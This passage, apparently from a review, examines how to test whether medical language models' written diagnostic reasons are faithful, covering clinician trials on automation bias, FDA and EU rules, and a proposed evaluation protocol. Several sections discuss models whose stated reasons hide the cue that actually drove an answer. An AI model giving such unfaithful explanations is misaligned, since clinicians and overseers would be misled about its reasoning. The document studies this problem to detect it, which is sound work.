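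Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a single reviewer screened their sources and that they did not keep a complete search log, so their statement is a fair report of what they found but not of all the work that exists. It would be more accurate to say that these studies mostly concern a patient's race or gender, or the wording of a question. Only Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model got from a patient's findings to a possible diagnosis and then to an answer, and they confirmed this by intervention in a single case.

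### What public weights make possible

Outsiders can use all of these methods on BioGPT and ChatDoctor because their weights are public. With BioGPT, they could write a second version of the abstract about family meetings for caregivers, changing the confidence interval so that it excludes 1. Patching the activations for the interval from one version into the other would show whether BioGPT's "no" depends on the statistics. Patching those for the phrase "was not superior to usual care" would test whether the answer depends on that wording instead. These tests could explain how BioGPT classifies an abstract, but not how it would diagnose a patient.

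ChatDoctor is a better subject for research on diagnosis. In the headache case, researchers could patch the activations for the patient's cold and measure how the probability of "sinusitis" changes. To identify features they can name, they would need a sparse autoencoder that fits the model. Ahsan and Wallace studied the chat version of Gemma 2 with existing autoencoders trained on the base version. An autoencoder trained on LLaMA-7B might also work on ChatDoctor, which is a fine-tuned version of that model, but researchers would have to check that it still reproduced the activations.

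Even with these methods, ChatDoctor would be harder to read than a short decision tree, because named features are only approximations that someone has to label and test. The race experiments show how a correct label can still lead to a wrong conclusion about what drives an answer. The model may also not follow the same path for the next patient as the one researchers confirmed for the last, so they would have to repeat the work on many cases before a clinician could rely on the finding.

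Outsiders cannot study the inside of Med-PaLM 2 because they cannot record or change its activations. Google could, but explaining the model's exam answers would take an unusual amount of work. An attribution graph covers the choice of a single token, and under ensemble refinement each exam answer depended on 44 written explanations, each many tokens long.

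## Do written explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses?

Few clinicians will study a model's activations. Most will see only a diagnosis, perhaps with written reasons, and have to decide whether to act on it. The practical argument for showing the reasons is that they help clinicians accept the model's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones. Savage and colleagues found some support for this, because physicians in their study found more faulty logic in the rationales for wrong diagnoses than in those for correct ones. But those physicians were reading to find faults. Reasons can help in this way even if they don't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, but only if the clinician examines them.

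### Counting the wrong advice that doctors accept

Agreement with the model is a poor measure of success, because a doctor who always agrees also accepts the model's mistakes. Trust is a poor measure too. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople placed about equal trust in the more accurate and less accurate models. Average accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise while doctors get worse at catching errors.

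Written explanations can raise a doctor's accuracy without helping the doctor tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 and the doctor in 20. If the model gives only a diagnosis and the doctor switches to it half the time, regardless of who is right, the doctor ends up with 40 + 10 = 50 correct diagnoses. If the model adds fluent reasons and the doctor switches 80 percent of the time, again regardless of who is right, the total rises to 64 + 4 = 68. Accuracy is 18 points higher because the doctor follows the model more often, but the doctor now gives up 16 correct diagnoses instead of 10.

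A better measure compares how often doctors accept wrong advice with and without the reasons:

Effect on wrong advice = P(accept | wrong advice, reasons shown) − P(accept | wrong advice, diagnosis only)

If explanations help doctors catch errors, doctors will accept wrong advice less often when it comes with an explanation. Researchers also need to compare how often doctors accept correct advice with and without an explanation, because a doctor who became suspicious of all advice would also accept less wrong advice.

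Researchers define "accepting" a model's wrong diagnosis in two ways. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked doctors for their own answer first, then counted how often doctors abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Other researchers count every final diagnosis that matches the model's wrong one, which includes mistakes the doctor would have made alone.

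A study can test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, which it lists as a limitation.

### Heatmaps and an early GPT-4 trial

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations on 457 US hospital clinicians. The AI was an image model, not a language model. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure, in two cases without AI and six with it. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model based its prediction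 on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the heatmaps helped, but it does not rule out that they reversed more than half of the loss.

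One of the biased models predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians know that low bone density does not cause pneumonia, so they could have rejected the prediction. But a coloured patch over a rib does not show that the model is using the patient's age, and Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating.

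Heatmaps have also added little to average accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

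In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether text from GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose cases. In late 2023, they gave 25 physicians GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and 25 others the usual resources only. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next tests. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

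In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians could ask GPT-4 for as many reasons as they liked, but using it barely improved their scores, even though GPT-4 scored higher than they did on its own. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the researchers refined the one used for GPT-4's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own. The researchers planted no errors and did not vary the explanations, so the trial cannot show how much wrong advice the physicians accepted. It does suggest that doctors can also make too little use of good advice.

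### When the advice is deliberately wrong

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations, while the other got a version with errors inserted into three of the six. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but recognizable to trained doctors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot.

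Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the losses in the cases with errors were about twice as large.

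Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Their comparison can't fully establish that, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation also lacked a correct one, and might have done just as badly with no advice. Jabbour and colleagues did test clinicians without advice, and found that they did much worse with a biased model, so automation bias probably explains part of the loss in Qazi's study too.

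Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

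### A diagnosis, a list or a chain of thought

These experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do, but testing whether written explanations reduce that harm requires varying the explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short text and at least one scan per case. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output and added no others.

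| | Diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
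| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures do not show that it does this better than a bare diagnosis. The radiologists accepted wrong advice about equally often whether or not they could read the steps. For the bare diagnosis, with 24 radiologists and five wrong diagnoses, the two percentages in the first column work out at 34 acceptances in 120, or 28 percent. For the chain of thought, there were 28 in 92, or 30 percent.

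Part of the extra accuracy probably came from GPT-4, which got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote a chain of thought. The radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses a little more readily. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which support mattered most.

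The 94.0 percent figure suggests that the radiologists were not checking the steps, since they followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the chain of thought was wrong as when it was right. They may have recognized the disease on the scan and ignored the explanation.

The list of five did worst, although doctors are taught to think in such lists. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first item, the right disease was further down, but the radiologists mostly followed the first item. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options look complete and discourage readers from thinking of others. The seven cases may also have been harder. GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the chain-of-thought format, so the groups did not face the same wrong advice. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake unaided also counts as having followed the model. With so few wrong diagnoses,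 one deceptive case could shift a percentage substantially.

### Reasons that a doctor can look up

For the man with painful urination, a model might write that his culture grew nothing, that chlamydia does not grow on ordinary culture plates, and that the overall picture is most consistent with chlamydia. A doctor can check the first statement against the laboratory record in seconds and the second in a textbook. The third sounds like a reason but contains nothing they can check. A chain of thought usually mixes all three kinds of statement, so a study of its effect on doctors cannot show which kind they relied on.

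Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to the first kind, since clinicians could compare the heatmap with the X-ray. Chanda and colleagues tested cited sources. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question, and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

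The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the questions on which either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

| The physician judged that | Adopted CORA's correct answer | Gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| at least one passage supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
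| no passage supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When physicians thought that a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that are on topic but don't prove the diagnosis. For example, if CORA had answered "syphilis" for the man with painful urination, a guideline passage on unprotected sex and syphilis would be accurate and relevant without showing that he has syphilis.

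The table does not prove that the passages caused the switch. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have found them unconvincing because they were already sure of another diagnosis. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, but they may not have been able to. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the size of the citations' effect is unknown. The column on wrong advice is based on 48 decisions.

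The physicians also had reason to take a supporting passage seriously. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions for which most raters saw support, and on 65.8 percent of the others. In the 219 disagreements in the table, a physician who always deferred to CORA would have been right 171 times, whereas the physicians were right 141 times. Always deferring would have been more accurate on average, but it would have let through all 48 of CORA's errors, of which the physicians stopped 31. Whether their check was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to act on those errors than to miss correct advice.

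Chanda and colleagues also tested citations under favorable conditions. They used only questions for which the search software classified the evidence it found as sufficient, and fewer than half of the questions in their collection qualified. In other research they cite, even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers.

A warning that contains no medical reasons may work better than a written explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points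 higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the score does not directly count how often the physicians accepted an error. The traffic light would also fail where all the models share a mistake. Still, it gives doctors information about when to be careful that they can't get from a fluent explanation alone.

### The right to review the basis

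US law makes a version of the practical claim into a condition. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or certain diagnostic signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
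3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The quoted words come from the statute as reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy. A tool that reads scans, like GPT-4 in the radiology experiment, does not meet the first criterion, and one that advises patients directly, like ChatDoctor, does not meet the third.

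The FDA issued the current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. For the fourth criterion, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown. Another National Law Review article reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and the urgency of the decision, which can limit how much a doctor has time to review.

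Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, an industry body, interprets the guidance as applying the same test to generative AI as to any other software. Neither interpretation gives chains of thought special status.

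Whether an untested chain of thought could meet the fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the facts and medical knowledge that justify a recommendation, the chain might contribute, because a doctor can check those. If it means whatever led the software to its recommendation, the chain is not enough, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, as the hint tests showed.

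Even on the lenient reading, a chain of thought leaves out most of what the FDA recommends disclosing, including how often the model was wrong and a description of the patients on whom the developer validated it. A developer who relied on the chain alone would probably fall short. Adding that information would strengthen the developer's case, but the reasons given in the chain would still be untested.

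The statutory test is what the software is intended to enable, not what doctors do with it. Being able to review the basis for a recommendation does not ensure that doctors exercise independent judgement. Physicians in the CORA study had the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted and no patient waiting, and still changed 17 of 48 correct answers to wrong ones.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies more broadly, requiring providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. The article does not explicitly require a written rationale to be faithful. Legislation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according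 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

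## A set of tests that would reveal diagnostic reasoning

A doctor who reads a model's reasons cannot tell whether those reasons determined the diagnosis, so researchers have to test this before clinics use the model. Jiang and colleagues found no single instrument that covers clinical reasoning as they define it, but existing benchmarks contain many of the components needed for one. A team could combine these into six tests: revealing a case in stages, changing one decisive finding, removing the findings that the model cites, adding a misleading cue, intervening inside the model, and showing its reasons to clinicians.

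Before starting, the team would fix the model version, the prompts and the temperature, and write down which results will count for and against the model. Physicians should work through the same cases to show whether a low score is low by human standards. The man with painful urination can illustrate every test, but his case is in MedQA, and a real study needs many cases that the model has not seen. For this reason, *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built its benchmark, MedR-Bench, only from case reports published after July 2024. Even that doesn't guarantee that none of the models had trained on those reports.

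### Reveal the case in stages

The team first tells the model only that a 27-year-old man has had painful urination for three days. The team asks it to list possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100 percent, including one for "something else", and to name the information needed next. The team then reveals the sexual history, the physical examination, the white cells in the urine, the culture and finally a genetic test, and asks for a new list each time.

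The culture shows what to look for. In this invented example, the last column follows from the other two by Bayes' theorem:

| Diagnosis | Probability before the culture | Chance of a sterile culture with this diagnosis | Probability after a sterile culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia | 45% | 95% | 55% |
| Gonorrhoea | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| Ordinary bladder infection | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Something else | 10% | 95% | 12% |

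The sterile culture makes gonorrhoea slightly more likely, because it nearly rules out a bladder infection but doesn't distinguish gonorrhoea from chlamydia. A model has settled on a diagnosis too early if it raises chlamydia to 95 percent here and drops gonorrhoea, or if it was already certain after the sexual history. The mother's rheumatoid arthritis should not change the list.

The team can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to fill in the middle column itself. If its revised probabilities usually match what those figures imply, the model is at least consistent about what a culture result means. If they don't, its written account of how the evidence combines is a poor guide to its conclusions.

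*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this design. Its dataset has 25,174 notes on 3,437 emergency patients, but the reasoning test uses 194 cases with 787 items. Each case gives three to five possible diagnoses and adds evidence in steps. The model rates how each new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, using the −2 to +2 scale of script concordance tests, and ranks the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians rated the items independently, and a third settled disagreements. Together, the ratings, written reasons and final rankings produced 2,555 annotations.

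The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time, so a perfect match with their consensus is not a sensible target. On the final ranking of diagnoses, their rank correlation with each other was 0.77, while the best of eight models reached 0.63 against the consensus. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without extended thinking, although reasoning models had an advantage in the staged textbook cases of Rao and colleagues.

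Accuracy fell as evidence accumulated. Mehandru and colleagues say this was probably because the models carried early errors forward, but their own comparison gives a reason to doubt it. Seven of the eight models found the right diagnosis more often when they received the evidence in stages than when they received it all at once (68 versus 54 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash). If errors built up from stage to stage, the models should have done better with all the evidence at once, though the two tasks also had different formats.

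MedR-Bench also measures which test results a model requests. It has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases. In the diagnosis cases, a model can request results once, request them over several rounds, or receive all of them at the start. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 72, 76 and 90 percent of cases correctly, respectively. When limited to one round, it requested only 44 percent of the tests in the case report. Some of the others may have been unnecessary, but the gap in accuracy suggests that a complete vignette makes diagnosis considerably easier by supplying results the model might not request. For the man in the example, the team would check whether the model requests the genetic test before anyone mentions it.

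### Change one decisive finding

A matched case changes only the man's culture, which now grows *E. coli*. The leading diagnosis should become a bladder infection, and the explanation should cite the growth. The model might still reasonably suggest ruling out chlamydia, since he could have both. Another version changes only his holiday destination, from Cancun to Lisbon, which should not affect the diagnosis. If a model's diagnoses and reasons change with the culture result but not with the destination, that is good evidence that it uses the findings it mentions. Giving the same diagnosis for both cultures would be evidence against this, as would changing the diagnosis but keeping the old reasons.

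Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, compiled 217 such pairs in maternal and child health. Three clinicians wrote each story in the patient's or parent's voice, then changed as little as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs with only the original case right) / (all pairs with the original case right)

Without added reference material, the rate ranged from 26 percent for GPT-5.4 to 50 percent for GLM-5. Adewuyi and colleagues interpret this as diagnostic fixation, which they define as repeating the original diagnosis when it no longer fits. But the formula counts any wrong answer to the altered case, including a new diagnosis.

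Their detailed counts for GPT-4o with their own retrieval method suggest that its Bias Trap Rate is just its error rate on altered cases. The model got both cases right in 107 pairs, only the original in 60, only the altered case in 32 and neither in 18. It therefore failed the altered case in 60 of 167 pairs (35.9 percent) when it got the original right, and in 18 of 50 (36.0 percent) when it got the original wrong. Fixation might still exist if knowing the topic helped with both cases and cancelled out its effect, but the rate can't show that. A new study should count how often the model repeats the original diagnosis on the altered case.

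The benchmark also covers a single field, in English only, and another language model graded the answers.

### Remove the cited findings, singly and together

Suppose the model answers "chlamydia" and cites the unprotected sex, the white cells and the sterile culture. The team deletes one of these findings everywhere it appears and rewords the vignette so that it still reads naturally. The team then deletes the findings in pairs, and finally deletes all three.

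Earlier removal tests lacked control runs and could miss the influence of findings that support the same diagnosis. The team therefore removes such findings together as well as separately. As controls, it runs the unaltered vignette as often as the altered one, with the same settings, and deletes findings that the model did not cite, such as the diabetes and the trip. Where the software provides probabilities, the team records how much each removal changes them.

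The explanation gains support if removing cited findings changes the diagnosis, or its probability, more than removing uncited ones does and more than the control runs do. It loses support if removing the cited findings, even all at once, has no more effect than chance, or if the trip affects the diagnosis more than the culture does.

#### How many removals?

Suppose the answer changes after 10 percent of removals, about the rate that Afolabi and colleagues reported, and in 5 percent of control runs. The usual formula for the number of observations in each arm is

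n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent (two-sided), and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 removals and 430 control runs.

That assumes independent observations, but removals from the same question tend to give similar results, because the answers to some questions change more easily than others. With m removals per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of removals grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five removals per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the team needs about 780 removals in each arm, or 1,560 answers in total. These must come from 156 different questions, not from repeated runs of one vignette. Pairing each removal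 with a control run of the same question could lower the requirement, but a pilot study would have to estimate by how much.

### Add a cue and look for it in the explanation

The team now adds a referral letter that says "probable syphilis". In an invented result, the model answers "syphilis" in 4 of 200 runs without the letter and in 84 of 200 with it, so the letter accounts for about 80 of those answers. The disclosure rate is

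Disclosure rate = (explanations that credit the cue for the answer) / (answers that the cue caused)

If 60 explanations acknowledge following the letter, the disclosure rate is about 75 percent. A rate near 100 percent would mean that a doctor can usually see when the model has repeated a colleague's suspicion. A low rate would mean that the medical reasons in the explanations hide the letter's influence. A model that ignores the letter has done well, but its result doesn't show whether it would disclose a cue that influenced it, so the team needs several kinds of cue, including the patient's own theory and a diagnosis from an earlier visit. Some of the letters should be right, since the models that Afolabi and colleagues tested never disclosed a correct hint.

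### Intervene inside the model

With access to the activations, the team can patch those for the culture result from one version of the case into the other. It should first write down a prediction based only on the model's explanation. If the explanation cites the sterile culture as evidence for chlamydia, the prediction is that patching in the *E. coli* result will lower the log-odds of chlamydia much more than patching in another patient's sterile culture.

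If the predictions matched the results in most patients, that would be the strongest evidence that the written reasons describe the computation. If the activations for the holiday have a large effect but the explanation never mentions the holiday, the explanation is at best incomplete. A small effect for the culture counts less against the model, because information about the culture may affect the output through other activations.

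### Show the reasons to clinicians

A model could pass all of these tests and still mislead its users. The team therefore randomly assigns clinicians to work without advice, with the model's diagnosis alone, or with the diagnosis and the model's reasons for it. Both groups that receive advice must see the same wrong diagnoses, which might include "chlamydia" for the man whose culture grew *E. coli*. Earlier trials did not always ensure this consistency.

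The reasons help if clinicians accept fewer wrong diagnoses without rejecting more correct ones, and do harm if clinicians accept more wrong ones. Another group could see the reasons along with the result of the removal test, such as "deleting the culture result did not change this diagnosis". Comparing this group with the others would show whether knowing how faithful the reasons are helps clinicians.

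### What a grade for written reasoning can measure

Several of these tests produce explanations that someone has to grade. R-IDEA, the 10-point scale on which o1-preview got 78 perfect scores out of 80, comes from medical education. Raters using its predecessor, IDEA, which had the same four parts, agreed only moderately, with intraclass correlations between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement). R-IDEA reached 0.84. These figures come from notes by human trainees, and Jiang and colleagues point out that R-IDEA's reliability for language models still needs testing.

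Even a perfectly reliable rubric could not establish faithfulness. If one model weighed the culture and another reacted to the holiday, but both wrote the same note, a rater would have to give them the same score. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose seven scored domains in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* and say that testing faithfulness requires a separate experiment that alters the evidence or the reasoning.

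Grading the text is still worthwhile because it can locate medical errors. To build MedThink-Bench, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had experts write out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult questions. In one question, a patient develops pneumonia a week after being admitted with a stroke. The model correctly identified a bacterial infection and a hospital-acquired pneumonia but chose the wrong bacterium, so it received two of three points, whereas an accuracy score would only have marked the answer wrong.

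MedR-Bench scores correctness, the share of useful steps that are factually correct, separately from completeness, the share of reference steps that appear in the answer. The models scored around 90 percent or higher on correctness in most settings, but mostly between 70 and 80 percent on completeness. The reference steps come from the discussion sections of published case reports, written after the diagnosis was known. A model can therefore lose points on completeness for reaching the diagnosis through different but sound reasoning.

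#### Omissions that matter

Some missing steps are more serious than others. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, grades answers against criteria written by physicians, each with its own weight, and harmful content can lower the score. Mehandru and colleagues cite a score of 32 percent for frontier models on its "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations. The grade also covers communication and how well an answer follows instructions, so a high score is not specifically a sign of good diagnostic reasoning.

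For the man with painful urination, a rubric might have nine minor criteria and an essential one, which is that the model tests or treats for gonorrhoea. A model that meets only the minor criteria scores 90 percent if all ten count equally. If the essential criterion has a weight of five and the others one each, it scores 9 out of 14, or 64 percent. Jiang and colleagues recommend a cap, so that no number of minor points can make up for a dangerous omission. They cite a study by Ismail and colleagues with five scenarios and 184 criteria, in which models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the most critical ones. Five scenarios are too few for a general estimate, but an unweighted score would have hidden the models' poor results on the critical criteria.

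#### From "possible" to "definite"

A model may also drop the uncertainty from a diagnosis when it writes up the case. The protocol should check whether a model that gave gonorrhoea a 30 percent probability still writes "possible gonorrhoea" in its summary for the next doctor. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested something similar in *Possible or Definite?*, using 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 statements marked for certainty on a five-level scale. Three models summarized the documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When the models still mentioned a condition, they kept its original level of certainty 34 to 46 percent of the time, and in 38 to 45 percent of cases they made the statement definite. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 63 percent.

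When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of uncertainty correctly in 78 percent of cases, so an inability to recognize uncertainty does not fully explain the problem. BERTScore, the measure that ChatDoctor's developers used, did not reveal the problem because it was about 82 percent in every condition.

The study tests rewriting rather than diagnosis. About a third of its statements are plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the overall rates include more than uncertain statements. A rule-based program marked the statements, and reviewers found 82 percent of a sample correct.

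### Can the doctor believe the percentages?

A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 80 percent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80 percent. But a model that is right 70 percent of the time and always gives a probability of 70 percent is also perfectly calibrated, and a doctor can't use its figures to decide which diagnoses to question.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Take three models that are each right in 70 of 100 cases:

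- One always states 90 percent and scores 0.25.
- Another always states 70 percent and scores 0.21.
- The last states 90 percent in 60 cases, of which it gets 54 right, and 40 percent in the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. It scores 0.15.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and earlier on 1,965 versions of 655 exam questions. The models' average confidence was 76.1 percent when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong. GPT-4o, one of the most accurate, had a gap of only five points. Newer models may do better, but a team should measure this before showing doctors any confidence percentages. In the staged test, the team can calculate a Brier score for each stage, which would reveal a model that is overconfident early and reasonable later.

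### Can another model do the grading?

Grading thousands of explanations by hand is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that human evaluation took about 3,700 minutes, while a language model given the experts' reference steps took 311. The model's scores correlated well with the experts' scores (0.68 to 0.87). Without the reference steps, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and the judge model scored the 12 models far too high, at 0.82 to 0.91 compared with the experts' 0.45 to 0.76. Small judge models gave scores that were too high even with the reference steps.

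A high correlation does not mean that the judge gives the right grades, since a judge that added 0.2 to every score would correlate perfectly with the experts. Raw agreement can mislead too. Suppose a physician and an automated judge each accept 80 of 100 explanations and agree on 82 of them. If they had graded at random with the same acceptance rates, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

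κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.44

Despite the 82 percent figure, the judge achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit by Norman and colleagues of 21 judge models and roughly half a million judgements, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Some judges were also consistent from one run to the next while strongly favouring answers in a particular position, so repeating the grading would not reveal this bias.

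MedR-Bench depends heavily on one model, GPT-4o, which turned the case reports into structured cases, simulated the patient and graded the answers. Human evaluators confirmed 90 to 99 percent of its verdicts in samples of 100, but they were checking existing verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if they had graded the answers themselves.

A team that uses an automated judge should choose one from a different developer than the model under test, give it reference steps, and vary the order of the answers. Physicians should grade a random sample without seeing the judge's grades, and the team should report kappa for the agreement between them. HealthBench comes with physicians' labels for checking its judge, which *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) adapted to maternal health. (Despite the name, this is a different benchmark from the one with 217 pairs.) Physicians should probably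 grade every answer on the essential criteria, such as the gonorrhoea test.

### Which tests can outsiders run?

Outsiders can run the whole protocol on ChatDoctor, although it may need prompting to give reasons and may not produce sensible percentages. A team with the weights can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to each diagnosis.

BioGPT is also open, but a team could only test its calibration on PubMedQA and study what determines its "yes" or "no" answer about an abstract. There would be no explanation from the model to compare with those findings.

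Outsiders cannot run any of the tests on the original Med-PaLM 2. If Google let them query it, they could run all of them except the internal one. Google would have to keep the same version available throughout, since an update partway through would ruin the control runs. It would also have to search the training text for the test cases and decide whether to offer the model with ensemble refinement or with a single chain of thought. With ensemble refinement, each of the 1,560 answers in the removal test would require 44 explanations, almost 69,000 in total. A single chain of thought would take much less computation, but the results would not apply to the procedure that produced the exam scores.

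| Test | Access it needs | BioGPT | ChatDoctor | What Google would have to provide for Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case in stages | Repeated questions; token probabilities are useful | Only by comparing the probabilities of listed diagnoses | Yes | A fixed version that outsiders can question, ideally with token probabilities |
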